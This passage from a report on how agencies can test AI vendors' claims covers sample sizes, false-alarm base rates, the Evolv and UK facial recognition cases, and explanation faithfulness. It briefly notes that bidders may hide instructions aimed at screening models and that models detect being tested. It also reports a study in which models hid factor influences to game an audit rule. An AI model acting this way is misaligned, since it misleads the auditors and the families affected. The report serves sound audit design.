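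California has started with attestation, in which a vendor describes its own safeguards and vouches for them. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26*, issued on March 30, 2026, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certifications that would let vendors "attest to and explain" their policies. That deadline passed in late July, and the recommendations do not seem to have been published. According to the law firm Akin Gump's analysis, also titled *Executive Order N-5-26*, the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts.

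California has since taken a separate step toward outside checks. The Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions a law, signed in September, that regulates AI auditors and sets up certification for independent organizations to review AI systems for safety risks. An attestation checked by one of these organizations would be worth much more than one from the vendor alone, but the March order predates the law.

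The UK's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advise buyers to assess their own data before they start and to describe the problem instead of specifying a solution. This helps with the first step, but the guidelines are voluntary and do not require anyone to run a test. The Open Contracting guide is also voluntary. It is most useful for scoring and record-keeping, and its suggested criteria include how well the product fits the problem, how the vendor handles bias and what the system will cost over its lifetime.

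### Who does the checking

Even a strict rule is of little use if nobody at the agency can apply it. GAO found a shortage of experts at all five agencies. For example, officials working on a VA system that helps assess benefit claims said they struggled even to write criteria for choosing a vendor. Small agencies may be worse off, since Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that AI use is concentrated in a handful of large ones.

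A determined vendor can also outlast a small review team. FedRAMP, the federal program that reviews the security of cloud services, spent five years examining a Microsoft product. ProPublica found that FedRAMP approved the product despite serious reservations, partly because it lacked the resources to continue. FedRAMP has since lost staff, so agencies depend more on assessors paid by the vendors.

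Sharing test results would help small agencies. GSA already runs leading models through performance tests for its own chatbot platform, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. A small agency could start from results like these and have its one data scientist focus on the demonstration. That seems a better use of the data scientist's limited time than reading vendors' documents, most of which a careful generalist can check for gaps.

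AI could do some of the remaining work. A model can check whether a bid answers every question, find error rates that differ between documents, and search for lawsuits under a company's former names. It is harder to judge which of two good-looking proposals is better. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs, all about AI safety. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

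A model might do better on real bids than on research proposals, because bids come with prices and test results. But bidders have a reason to tailor their writing to the model that will read it, and some may hide instructions to it in their files. One of the bidders could even be the supplier of the screening model. For now, it seems sensible to use AI to look for gaps and contradictions and leave the scoring to people. An agency that wants to go further could first test the model on old tenders for which the agency knows how the products turned out.

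### Small suppliers

The main argument against heavy checks is that they favor large companies. A document request or an outside audit costs about the same whether the contract is worth $1 million or $100 million. Even at the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a basic frontier AI audit would cost a third of what West Virginia paid for its screening software. A start-up may also run out of money during a two-year award process. VA leaders told GAO that, at this pace, agencies are no longer buying innovation.

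Agencies can scale the checks to the risk. The Energy Department uses lighter impact assessments for low- and moderate-impact systems. The Open Contracting guide suggests only essential due diligence for purchases too small to need a tender. But price is a poor measure of risk, since a free chatbot that handles medical records would fall below any spending threshold.

The agency can also do more of the testing work itself. If it supplies the test cases and counts the errors, a small vendor only has to provide access to its product. After its early trouble with requirements, Maven gave several vendors relatively small contracts to try out their systems before it committed to larger ones. Such tests may even help small companies, because comparing vendors by their documents favors those with the largest compliance departments.

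Hickok replies instead that the burden is justified because AI can lead to wrongful arrests or cut off people's benefits by mistake. The more than 20 procurement professionals Hickok interviewed all wanted robust evaluations before deployment, but they were buyers, and small vendors might have answered differently.

Light checks do not guarantee small suppliers a fair chance either. Few could afford to sell to the whole federal government for $1 per agency. OneGov began in April 2025, and its first direct contract with a small business came in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

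## Testing claims about accuracy and safety

A demonstration on a few dozen cases can expose a weak product, but establishing a low error rate requires a larger test with rules the agency has set in advance. The method is much the same whether the agency runs the test itself or pays a laboratory to do it.

### Setting up the test

The agency should set its pass mark when it writes out the claim, before testing begins. The pass mark should include separate limits for false alarms and misses, because a vendor can usually reduce one by allowing more of the other. The agency should also set the number of test cases in advance, because adding cases until the results look right makes a bad product more likely to pass.

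The agency should test the tool on cases from its own files that the vendor has never seen. This is called a held-out test, and it keeps the vendor from tuning the tool to the answers. A benefits agency might draw 2,000 of last year's decisions at random and have experienced caseworkers review them again without seeing the tool's output. Old fraud investigations would be easier to collect, but they cover only people who were already suspected, so a tool could score well by repeating those suspicions. Once the vendor learns which cases its tool got wrong, it can tune the next version to them, so the agency should keep some cases in reserve for testing that version.

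The agency should run the same cases through its present method and through a simple alternative, such as random selection or a rule like "check every household whose income changed this month". Rotterdam learned from such a comparison that its fraud model improved little on random selection.

The agency should also count both kinds of error separately for each group the system might treat differently, such as applicants who write in another language. The test needs enough cases from each group, and this often determines how large the whole test must be.

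### How many cases are enough

A tool with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent tests in a row. So if a tool passes all 300, the result supports a claim that its failure rate is under 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, if a tool passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n.

By this rule, 30 clean tests support only a claim that the failure rate is under 10%, and 3,000 support a claim of under 0.1%. Supporting a rate of 0.001%, like the one Pieces Technologies advertised, takes about 300,000. If one test fails, supporting a claim of under 1% takes about 475 tests instead of 300. An agency that wants to support that claim for each of four language groups needs 300 clean tests per group, or 1,200 in all.

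The test cases have to be independent of one another. Ten applications from one household, or one question worded ten ways, provide much less evidence than ten unrelated cases. The cases also have to resemble the real caseload, since results on 300 easy cases are weak evidence of how a system handles hard ones.

### How many flags are right

Vendors of fraud-detection tools often quote sensitivity (also called recall), the share of fraudulent cases that the tool flags, and specificity, the share of honest cases that it does not flag. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 claimants are committing fraud, and that a tool has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

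| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged people, about 15%, are committing fraud. The tool wrongly flags only 5% of honest claimants, but honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1.

Catching every fraudster would raise the share of flags that are right from 15% to only 17%, while raising the specificity to 99% would raise it to 48%. An agency looking for rare problems should therefore usually question the vendor about false alarms first. It should also ask what mix of cases the vendor used, because 95% of this tool's flags would be right in a demonstration where half the cases were fraudulent.

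The tool is still about fifteen times better than random selection, but whether it is worth using depends on what happens to the people it flags. It may be tolerable for caseworkers to check the pay slips of 495 honest people unnecessarily, but if the agency suspends payments, those people lose their income.

Rare problems also make misses hard to measure. A random sample of 1,000 claimants would contain about 10 fraudsters, and a tool that caught all 10 could still miss up to a quarter of fraudsters overall. To support a claim that the tool misses fewer than 1%, the agency would need about 300 fraudsters, or about 30,000 random cases. It can save work by adding known frauds to the sample, but its existing methods already caught those, so they are probably easier to spot.

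### Silent trials

A tool that passes a test on last year's files may still fail on live work, where records arrive late and applicants leave fields blank. In a silent trial, the tool processes live cases for a few weeks or months, but the people handling those cases don't see its output, so it affects nobody. Reviewers later work out the right answers for a random sample of the cases it flagged and another of the cases it didn't.

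The trial still uses real people's data, so the agency needs a legal basis for it. It should also decide beforehand what to do if the tool seems to have found something urgent, such as a family about to lose food aid by mistake.

A silent trial can't show how staff will react to the tool's output. Some may accept every flag, while others may ignore the tool. The agency can study this separately by showing caseworkers the tool's output on closed cases, some of it wrong, and counting how often they notice the errors. A live pilot, like the one Amsterdam ran with a welfare model, should come after both tests.

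### Why a benchmark score may not support a safety claim

Vendors often offer a score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models, instead of a local test. A benchmark's "construct validity" is how well it measures the property it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences, warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and that property can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and policy that lacks robust evidence. The review includes a checklist for benchmark developers, and a buyer could apply the same idea by asking why success on these tasks should count as safety.

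A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests may score well on a safety benchmark and still tell people who are eligible for benefits not to apply.

A language model may also score well on a published benchmark because the questions and answers were in its training data, much of which comes from the web. Testing the model on the agency's own unpublished cases is a good defense, as long as no one at the agency has already entered them into a public chatbot.

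Selective reporting is harder to detect. Suppose a vendor tests a product with no real advantage on 20 benchmarks, and on each one it has a 5% chance of looking better than its rivals by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that it looks better on at least one benchmark is about 64%. The agency should therefore ask for every result, including those from versions that the vendor abandoned.

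Even a sound score comes from a test setting that may differ from the agency's. The benchmark may use tidy English text while the agency receives scanned handwriting, or the vendor may have tested the model without the agency's documents and filters. Recent models also often detect that they are being tested, which makes their test behavior weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

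Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners for the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the US, Evolv made false claims about how well its AI could tell weapons from harmless belongings. The company had said that the scanners could detect all weapons while ignoring items such as laptops, binders and water bottles (MyChesCo, *FTC Targets Evolv Technologies Over Alleged False Claims About AI Security Scanners*). It also said that they did this better than metal detectors (Holyoak, 2024, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*).

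The "all weapons" claim is at least easy to test, because a single missed knife disproves it. BBC investigations found that it was false. Gizmodo's *Feds say Evolv is over hyping AI tech in gun detectors* describes an FTC court filing, according to which a student carried a 7-inch knife through an Evolv scanner at a New York school in October 2022. Scanners had also missed an off-duty police officer's gun and raised an alarm over a student's lunchbox. After the knife incident, the school made its scanner more sensitive, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%. Any detector has this trade-off, so a buyer needs to know the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting.

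In March 2024, New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, presented Evolv's scanner as a way to keep guns out of the subway. Fortune (2024) reported at the time that Evolv had been accused of doctoring the results of software tests. The city went ahead with a 30-day trial that summer. "This is good technology," Adams said at the launch, according to ABC News' *New York City turns to AI-powered scanners*. ArcaMax reported that he called it "very impressive" in late August, after the trial had ended but before the police had released any figures.

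The figures came out in October, in a four-sentence police statement. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the counts:

- 2,749 scans at 20 stations
- 118 false alarms, or 4.29% of scans
- no guns

The scanners also found 12 knives, but the police would not tell reporters whether these were illegal blades or pocket knives that riders are allowed to carry, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). If each knife set off one alarm, about 9% of alarms led to a knife of any kind. The statement did not include how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused.

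These counts provide some evidence about how often the scanner gives false alarms. At the same rate, 100,000 scans would produce about 4,300 false alarms. But the counts provide almost no evidence about whether the scanner detects guns. Nobody may have carried one through, or the scanner may have missed one. The police reported no searches of riders who had passed without an alarm, and someone with a gun could have refused the scan or used another entrance.

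A better test could have used officers instead of riders. Some would have walked through Evolv's scanner with unloaded guns and knives hidden in different places, mixed in with colleagues carrying laptops and umbrellas. For each type of weapon, 300 passes without a miss would have supported a miss rate under 1%. Sending the same people through an ordinary metal detector would have tested the claim that Evolv's product was better.

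In November 2024, a month after the police released their figures, the FTC announced a complaint against Evolv and a proposed settlement that would ban unsupported claims about the scanners' ability to detect weapons and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv did not admit wrongdoing. The FTC's standard is also useful for buyers because it faults claims that lack adequate support, even if nobody has proved them false. New York's police said before releasing the results that they had not signed a contract with Evolv, so the trial at least came before any commitment to buy.

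### Facial recognition in UK policing

Some tests need data or skills that few agencies have, and a government laboratory can do them once for everyone. UK police forces run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. An officer submits a still image, perhaps from a security camera, and software from the company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. The software returns the photographs that score above a similarity threshold, and a trained operator and an investigator then review these possible matches.

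The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test this software. According to *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from actors' agencies and the police cadets. It built a test database of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914 searches, the database held no photograph of the volunteer, so any match was false.

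With no threshold, the software put the right photograph first in 99.9% of the searches where there was one to find. A vendor could truthfully have advertised that figure. But without a threshold, the software also suggests somebody when the right person isn't in the database. The laboratory therefore measured both kinds of result at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
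|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false-match rate was 2.7%, but the rate varied greatly between groups. It was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. It was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). If the laboratory had reported results only by ethnicity, nobody would have known that the false matches among Black people were almost entirely among women.

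A false match puts at risk the person whose custody photograph comes up, usually someone from the same group as the person in the search image. The laboratory estimated the demographic makeup of those wrongly matched if police searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top matches, compared with about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29% of the wrong top matches, compared with 69% of arrests.

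A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches but introduced a different disparity. The software then found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people and 87% of those for Black people. The zeros in the table's top row also need some caution, because the test included only 60 Black women and several photographs of one woman are not independent tests. On the most cautious reading, finding no false matches among 60 people suggests only that the false-match rate is no higher than about 5%.

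Police searches are probably harder than the laboratory's tests. The test photographs were mostly clear, while police may have only a blurred frame from a security camera. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The laboratory also did not test whether officers would catch the software's mistakes.

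### How officials responded

The police knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

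That fall is hard to interpret. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the lost leads must have been false. But if police images are much worse than the laboratory's, correct matches would score lower, and the higher threshold may have lost many of them. The police could have checked by testing both thresholds on past searches in which they had since identified the person.

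Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office published the report that December. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. Even when an independent laboratory produces a sound result, the body that commissioned it may control when others see it.

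The Home Office's summary says the software was more likely to return false matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police refused to disclose the threshold in use, but the summary says that at this setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

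The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that software's tests says that bidders' scores in the ministry's own test environment counted toward the choice. The laboratory then tested the winning software and found that, within a certain range of thresholds, it identified everyone correctly with no false matches in any group, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. This is much better than the old software's result, but the limits on what a clean test can prove still apply.

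Officials say the new software has no "statistically significant" bias, but that phrase can mislead. It means that a test found no difference too large to attribute to chance, and a small test may miss a real difference. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software's false-match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but the laboratory judged the differences at that setting too small to be significant. An earlier test of software from the company NEC found no significant bias at medium thresholds, but that test was based on only eight false matches, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. An agency should ask for the error counts and the largest difference the test could have missed.

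A result also applies only to the version that the laboratory tested. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and that the company says upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. The laboratory was right to test 5.5, since police relied on that version. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that Essex Police justified its threshold for Corsight's software with a figure from the test of NEC's. This was a mistake because each company scores similarity on its own scale, so a threshold that is fair for one product may be unfair for another.

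In the meantime, the Home Office relied on human review. It said that trained staff checked every possible match, and the police reissued their guidance. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a facial recognition match was only a lead that needed further inquiries, and that in a small number of cases officers relied on matches too heavily (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). They also found that the software was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. Police had made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible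 match (CaraComp, *Facial recognition technology*, 2026). That percentage does not measure how many of the matches were right.

Human review can be tested much like software. The police could give operators sets of possible matches, some without the right person, and count how often operators pick someone from those sets. Repeating the test for each ethnic group would show whether operators correct the software's bias or pass it on.

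## Testing explanations of individual decisions

Caseworkers can catch a system's mistakes more easily if they know why it produced a result, and people an agency turns down usually want to know why too. Post-hoc explanations, which software computes after the result, tend to look sensible whether or not they match what the model did, so an agency has to test them separately from the model's accuracy.

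### What the tools produce

Suppose a state refuses a family's application for food aid after a model gives it a score of 0.90, where anything above 0.50 means "probably ineligible". Three facts in the file are unusual. Wage records show more income than the family reported (A), the address doesn't match state records (B), and a rent receipt is missing (C). A tester can reset some of these facts to typical values and run the model again. With invented figures, the results might be:

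| Facts left as they are | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A (income) | 0.60 |
| B (address) | 0.30 |
| C (receipt) | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.65 |
| B and C | 0.85 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 |

Many explanation tools make comparisons like these and condense them into something shorter. One of the most popular, SHAP, gives each fact a share of the credit for the score. Imagine switching the facts from typical values to the family's values one at a time, in every possible order. A fact's SHAP value is the average amount by which the score rises when its turn comes. In symbols, for fact j:

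Φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every group J of the other facts, including the empty group. |J| is the size of the group, and v(J) is the score when only the facts in J keep the family's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in J come before j. (SHAP usually fills in the remaining facts from many other cases and averages the results, but one typical value keeps the arithmetic short.)

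The income mismatch adds 0.50 to the score, or only 0.05 if both other facts have already been added. It comes last in a third of the possible orders, so its SHAP value is two-thirds of 0.50 plus one-third of 0.05, or 0.35. The address gets 0.30 and the receipt 0.15. The three values add up to 0.80, the gap between the family's score and the typical one.

Other tools produce a rule, sometimes called an "anchor", that describes when the model gives the same result. "Refused when wage records exceed reported income" is true in all four rows that include A. But the family could easily misread it to mean that correcting the income would be enough to change the decision, when that alone would leave the score at 0.85.

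A counterfactual explanation describes changes to a case that would produce a different result. No single correction would bring this family's score below 0.50, but correcting the income and either the receipt or the address would. A tool that reports only the income and receipt would leave out the address.

Some products also have a language model write the explanation in prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, concludes that language models are better suited to putting an auditable ranking into words than to replacing the tool that computes it. An agency vetting such a product should test the ranking first and then check that the prose matches it.

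### Three measures of faithfulness

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight ways to measure faithfulness, that is, how accurately an explanation reflects the model. Three of them are:

- Sufficiency is the full score minus the score with only the listed facts left in place. Lower is better, because it means the listed facts are nearly enough to produce the result.
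- Comprehensiveness is the full score minus the score with the listed facts removed. Higher is better, because it means the result depends on them.
- Infidelity applies to explanations that give each fact a number. It is the average squared gap between the change in score that those numbers predict and the change that occurs when a tester alters the facts. Lower is better.

Suppose one tool explains the family's refusal by listing only the income mismatch, and another lists only the address.

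| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A (income) | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| B (address) | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 |

The income explanation does better on sufficiency, and the address explanation does better on comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. The income mismatch is enough by itself to get the family refused, but removing it barely changes the family's score because the other two facts almost make up for its absence.

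Infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester resets one fact at a time, the score falls by 0.05 for the income, 0.25 for the address and 0.10 for the receipt. The SHAP values predicted falls of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.15, so their infidelity is about 0.03, while a rival list of the observed falls would score a perfect zero. But if the tester resets all three facts together, the score falls by 0.80, which is exactly the total of the SHAP values and twice the rival list's total of 0.40.

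Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can disagree in this way at once. They construct a model with four inputs and three explanations of the same result, and each measure rates a different explanation as the best. The model is an ordinary one, since adding an input never lowers its score. In their view, the measures disagree because "accurately reflects the model" doesn't specify what an explanation should tell its reader. A list of facts could mean "these were enough" or "without these, the result would change".

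A buyer therefore has to choose and justify a measure before the test. A vendor that can choose after seeing the results will naturally pick the measure on which its tool did best. Comprehensiveness fits better if the explanation is meant to help families correct their files, and sufficiency fits better if a caseworker will use it to judge whether the listed facts alone could support a refusal.

### Notices for refused credit

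When a US lender refuses credit, it must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rule, Regulation B, says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method for selecting the reasons. In 2025 the federal regulator withdrew its guidance on applying this duty to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

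Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed a method that Shanklin and colleagues examine in detail. The method groups the model's inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, uses a version of SHAP to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares.

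The reasons given to an applicant depend on the reference profile used for comparison. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with an applicant who was better than 75% of others on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing mark, because the notice should tell people where they fell short of approval rather than excellence. One of the regulation's examples also compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score. A benefits agency should ask its vendor which reference profile it used, since every figure in the family's table depends on what counts as typical.

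Deciding what to do is harder when factors work together. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method gives each of the first two factors 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either half of the combination would lower the risk by the full 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of heavy credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

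Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a flaw. If a model applies a penalty when either of two problems is present, an applicant who has both gains nothing by fixing one, so the ranking gives neither problem any weight. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases. They advise stating which purpose the notice serves and justifying the method by that purpose. An agency could reasonably require a vendor to do this in writing.

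### When an explanation tells people anything new

An explanation can be faithful but useless, as it would be if a tool "explained" the family's score of 0.90 by repeating it. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) set the minimum standard that an explanation should tell its reader something about how the model treats other cases.

They start with everything the reader already knows, such as the type of model and the family's score. Many possible models fit that knowledge. The explanation then rules out every model that would have produced a different explanation. It counts as informative if, for some samples of other cases, the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of results that was possible before. If S is a random sample of cases, the condition is that there is a positive probability that

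F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S

where F_predict is the set of models that fit the family's score, F_explain is the set that also fits the explanation, and the symbol means that the first set allows strictly fewer patterns than the second.

Common methods fail this test when the model can be arbitrarily complex. Several of the results concern decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions used to sort any one case.

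| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Rules with some exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Rules with no exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactuals from an ordinary search | Trees of unlimited depth, and smooth or continuous models without further limits | Trees with a depth limit |
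| Counterfactuals that are provably the closest | | Trees of any depth, and smooth or continuous models |
| Gradients (how the score responds to tiny changes) | Smooth models without further limits | Smooth models whose gradients are limited in size and cannot change quickly |

The reason is similar in each case. A SHAP explanation depends on the model's overall average and on its results for cases that share at least one exact value with the family's. A tree of unlimited depth can separate out any other cases and give them any scores without altering the family's SHAP values. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the same argument applies to any finite number of them. The argument doesn't apply to the exceptions in the table, because they guarantee the result for a whole region of cases. In practice, though, counterfactual tools search for a nearby case without guaranteeing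 that it is the closest.

An agency could respond by asking the vendor for a limit on the model's complexity and telling caseworkers what it is. But almost any limit satisfies the theorem, even if the explanation then reveals very little. The proof for trees relies on a sample with more cases than the tree has endpoints. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 endpoints, while one of depth 40 can have more than a trillion. Many commercial models add up hundreds of small trees, which together can be as complex as one very deep tree. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation needs to be useful.

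The result undermines a vendor's promise that a SHAP chart alone shows how a complex model will treat other families, but it doesn't show that explanations are wrong or worthless. The paper accepts that they can help developers find bugs or explore data, where an occasional false lead does little harm. The result concerns only what a reader can conclude with certainty, and an explanation might still make some conclusions more likely. It covers models that work on tables of data, not language models. The SHAP proof assumes that inputs vary continuously, like income, whereas benefits files contain many yes-or-no facts that thousands of households share. Passing the test is only a minimum, since an informative explanation can still be confusing or irrelevant.

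### Checking the facts that an explanation leaves out

Testers rarely have time to check every fact in every case. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking only the facts an explanation lists as important rewards explanations for leaving facts out.

One study examined language models that answer a question and then report how much each fact influenced the answer. To check a report, a tester replaces one fact several times and counts how often the answer changes. With only a few replacements the count is imprecise, so even an honest report loses some points. If the tester concentrates on facts with high reported influence, a fact with a reported influence of zero goes unchecked and loses no points. This gives the model an incentive to report zero influence, even if the scoring formula is perfectly fair. Adding bonus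 points for each reported fact creates the opposite problem, because the model can then gain points by listing facts that had no influence.

The remedy is to make some checks regardless of what the report contains. Zhang and colleagues first simulated an agent that always chose the highest-scoring report. When the report's contents determined what was checked, the agent hid about 37% of the influences. Reserving 10% of the checks for facts chosen independently of the report raised truthful reporting to about 98%, without increasing the total number of checks.

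The researchers then tested five commercial language models on questions from four benchmarks. When told the payoff for each possible report, the models almost always hid influences under the first rule and reported them truthfully when checks didn't depend on the report. They adapted much less when given only a description of the rule. Current models may therefore not exploit a weak audit rule on their own, but a vendor that tunes its product to pass an agency's test is probably better at noticing incentives.

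An agency with time for 400 checks could reserve 40 for facts that the explanations don't list. It could use some of those 40 to test facts that should never affect a decision, such as the applicant's language, because a vendor would least want the explanations to list them.

Changing one fact at a time also misses the effects of combinations, as the paper acknowledges. In the family's case, resetting any single fact leaves the score above 0.50, so a tester who looked only at the decision would conclude that none of the three mattered. It helps to record the score as well as the decision, and to reset some facts in pairs.

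### A test protocol

An agency can test an explanation tool on a few hundred past cases, drawn at random from those the model flagged or refused. As with accuracy, it should set the pass marks before testing. Starting with the cheapest test makes sense, because a tool that fails it may not be worth testing further.

The easiest test is for repeatability. The agency runs the tool twice on the same cases and counts how often the top three facts change. Some tools rely on random sampling, so their answers can differ even when the file is the same. The agency then makes trivial changes, such as adding a dollar to the family's income, and counts again.

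In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on models that classify malnutrition levels in regions of Madagascar. They compared SHAP with LIME, a tool that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behavior near one case. On a scale where 1 means that small changes to the input left the explanation unchanged, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700 for a model built from many decision trees. For a neural network, LIME scored slightly higher than SHAP, at 0.738 against 0.694. A vendor's stability score for one model is therefore weak evidence that the same tool will be stable on another. Stability also doesn't imply faithfulness, because a tool that listed the same three facts for every case would be perfectly stable even if the model didn't use those facts.

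The second test is whether different tools agree. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) is a good example to follow. Working with the nonprofit FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess had seven companies explain the same credit models and added several free tools for comparison. Some tools identified useful information about the models, but none was best at every task. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard center helped fund the project, but the companies under test did not choose the method.

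Two tools can disagree without either being wrong, because they may use different measures or the facts may overlap. Total pay includes overtime pay, for example, so one tool may credit the first and another the second. FinRegLab (2022) warned that users need to read the tools' output carefully for this reason. If two tools give different reasons for refusing a family, the agency needs to decide which reason it would defend at an appeal.

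Next, the tester runs deletion tests, resetting the listed facts and recording how far the score falls, then doing the same with an equal number of randomly chosen facts as a baseline. If the listed facts matter, resetting them should lower the score much more than resetting the random ones. The tester should also try the reverse, keeping the listed facts and resetting all the others. Resetting can create impossible households, such as one with no income but a recent pay slip, and the model's scores for these are hard to interpret. Taking the replacement values from similar real cases reduces this problem.

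Deletion tests can also fail when the model is too confident. For one of the models in the Madagascar study, the deletion score was 0.620 whether the researchers removed the top 3 features or 82 of the 83, so the test could not separate a good explanation from a bad one.

The same study shows how a "trust score" can mislead a buyer. Ralinirina and colleagues calculate a deletion score by subtracting the relative shift in the prediction from 1, so a score near 1 means that removing the top features barely changed the prediction. They describe it as a sign of a noticeable shift. LIME's top three features for the neural network scored 0.984, which they take as evidence that the network relies on those features, although removing them changed the prediction by less than 2% on average. The deletion score makes up half of the paper's trust score, so the trust score rewards explanations that list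 unimportant features. The agency should ask for the formula behind any such score and try it on a case where the right answer is obvious.

In the fourth test, the agency or a contractor creates obvious cases by building a practice model whose results depend on planted causes, such as a particular office code, and checks whether the tool finds them. At least one planted cause should be a combination of two facts, and another should be something the agency would find embarrassing, such as nationality. A glass-box model works well here because a person can read the right answer from it. A tool that misses planted causes is unlikely to find unknown ones, and even passing doesn't guarantee that the tool will work on the real model, which is likely to be messier.

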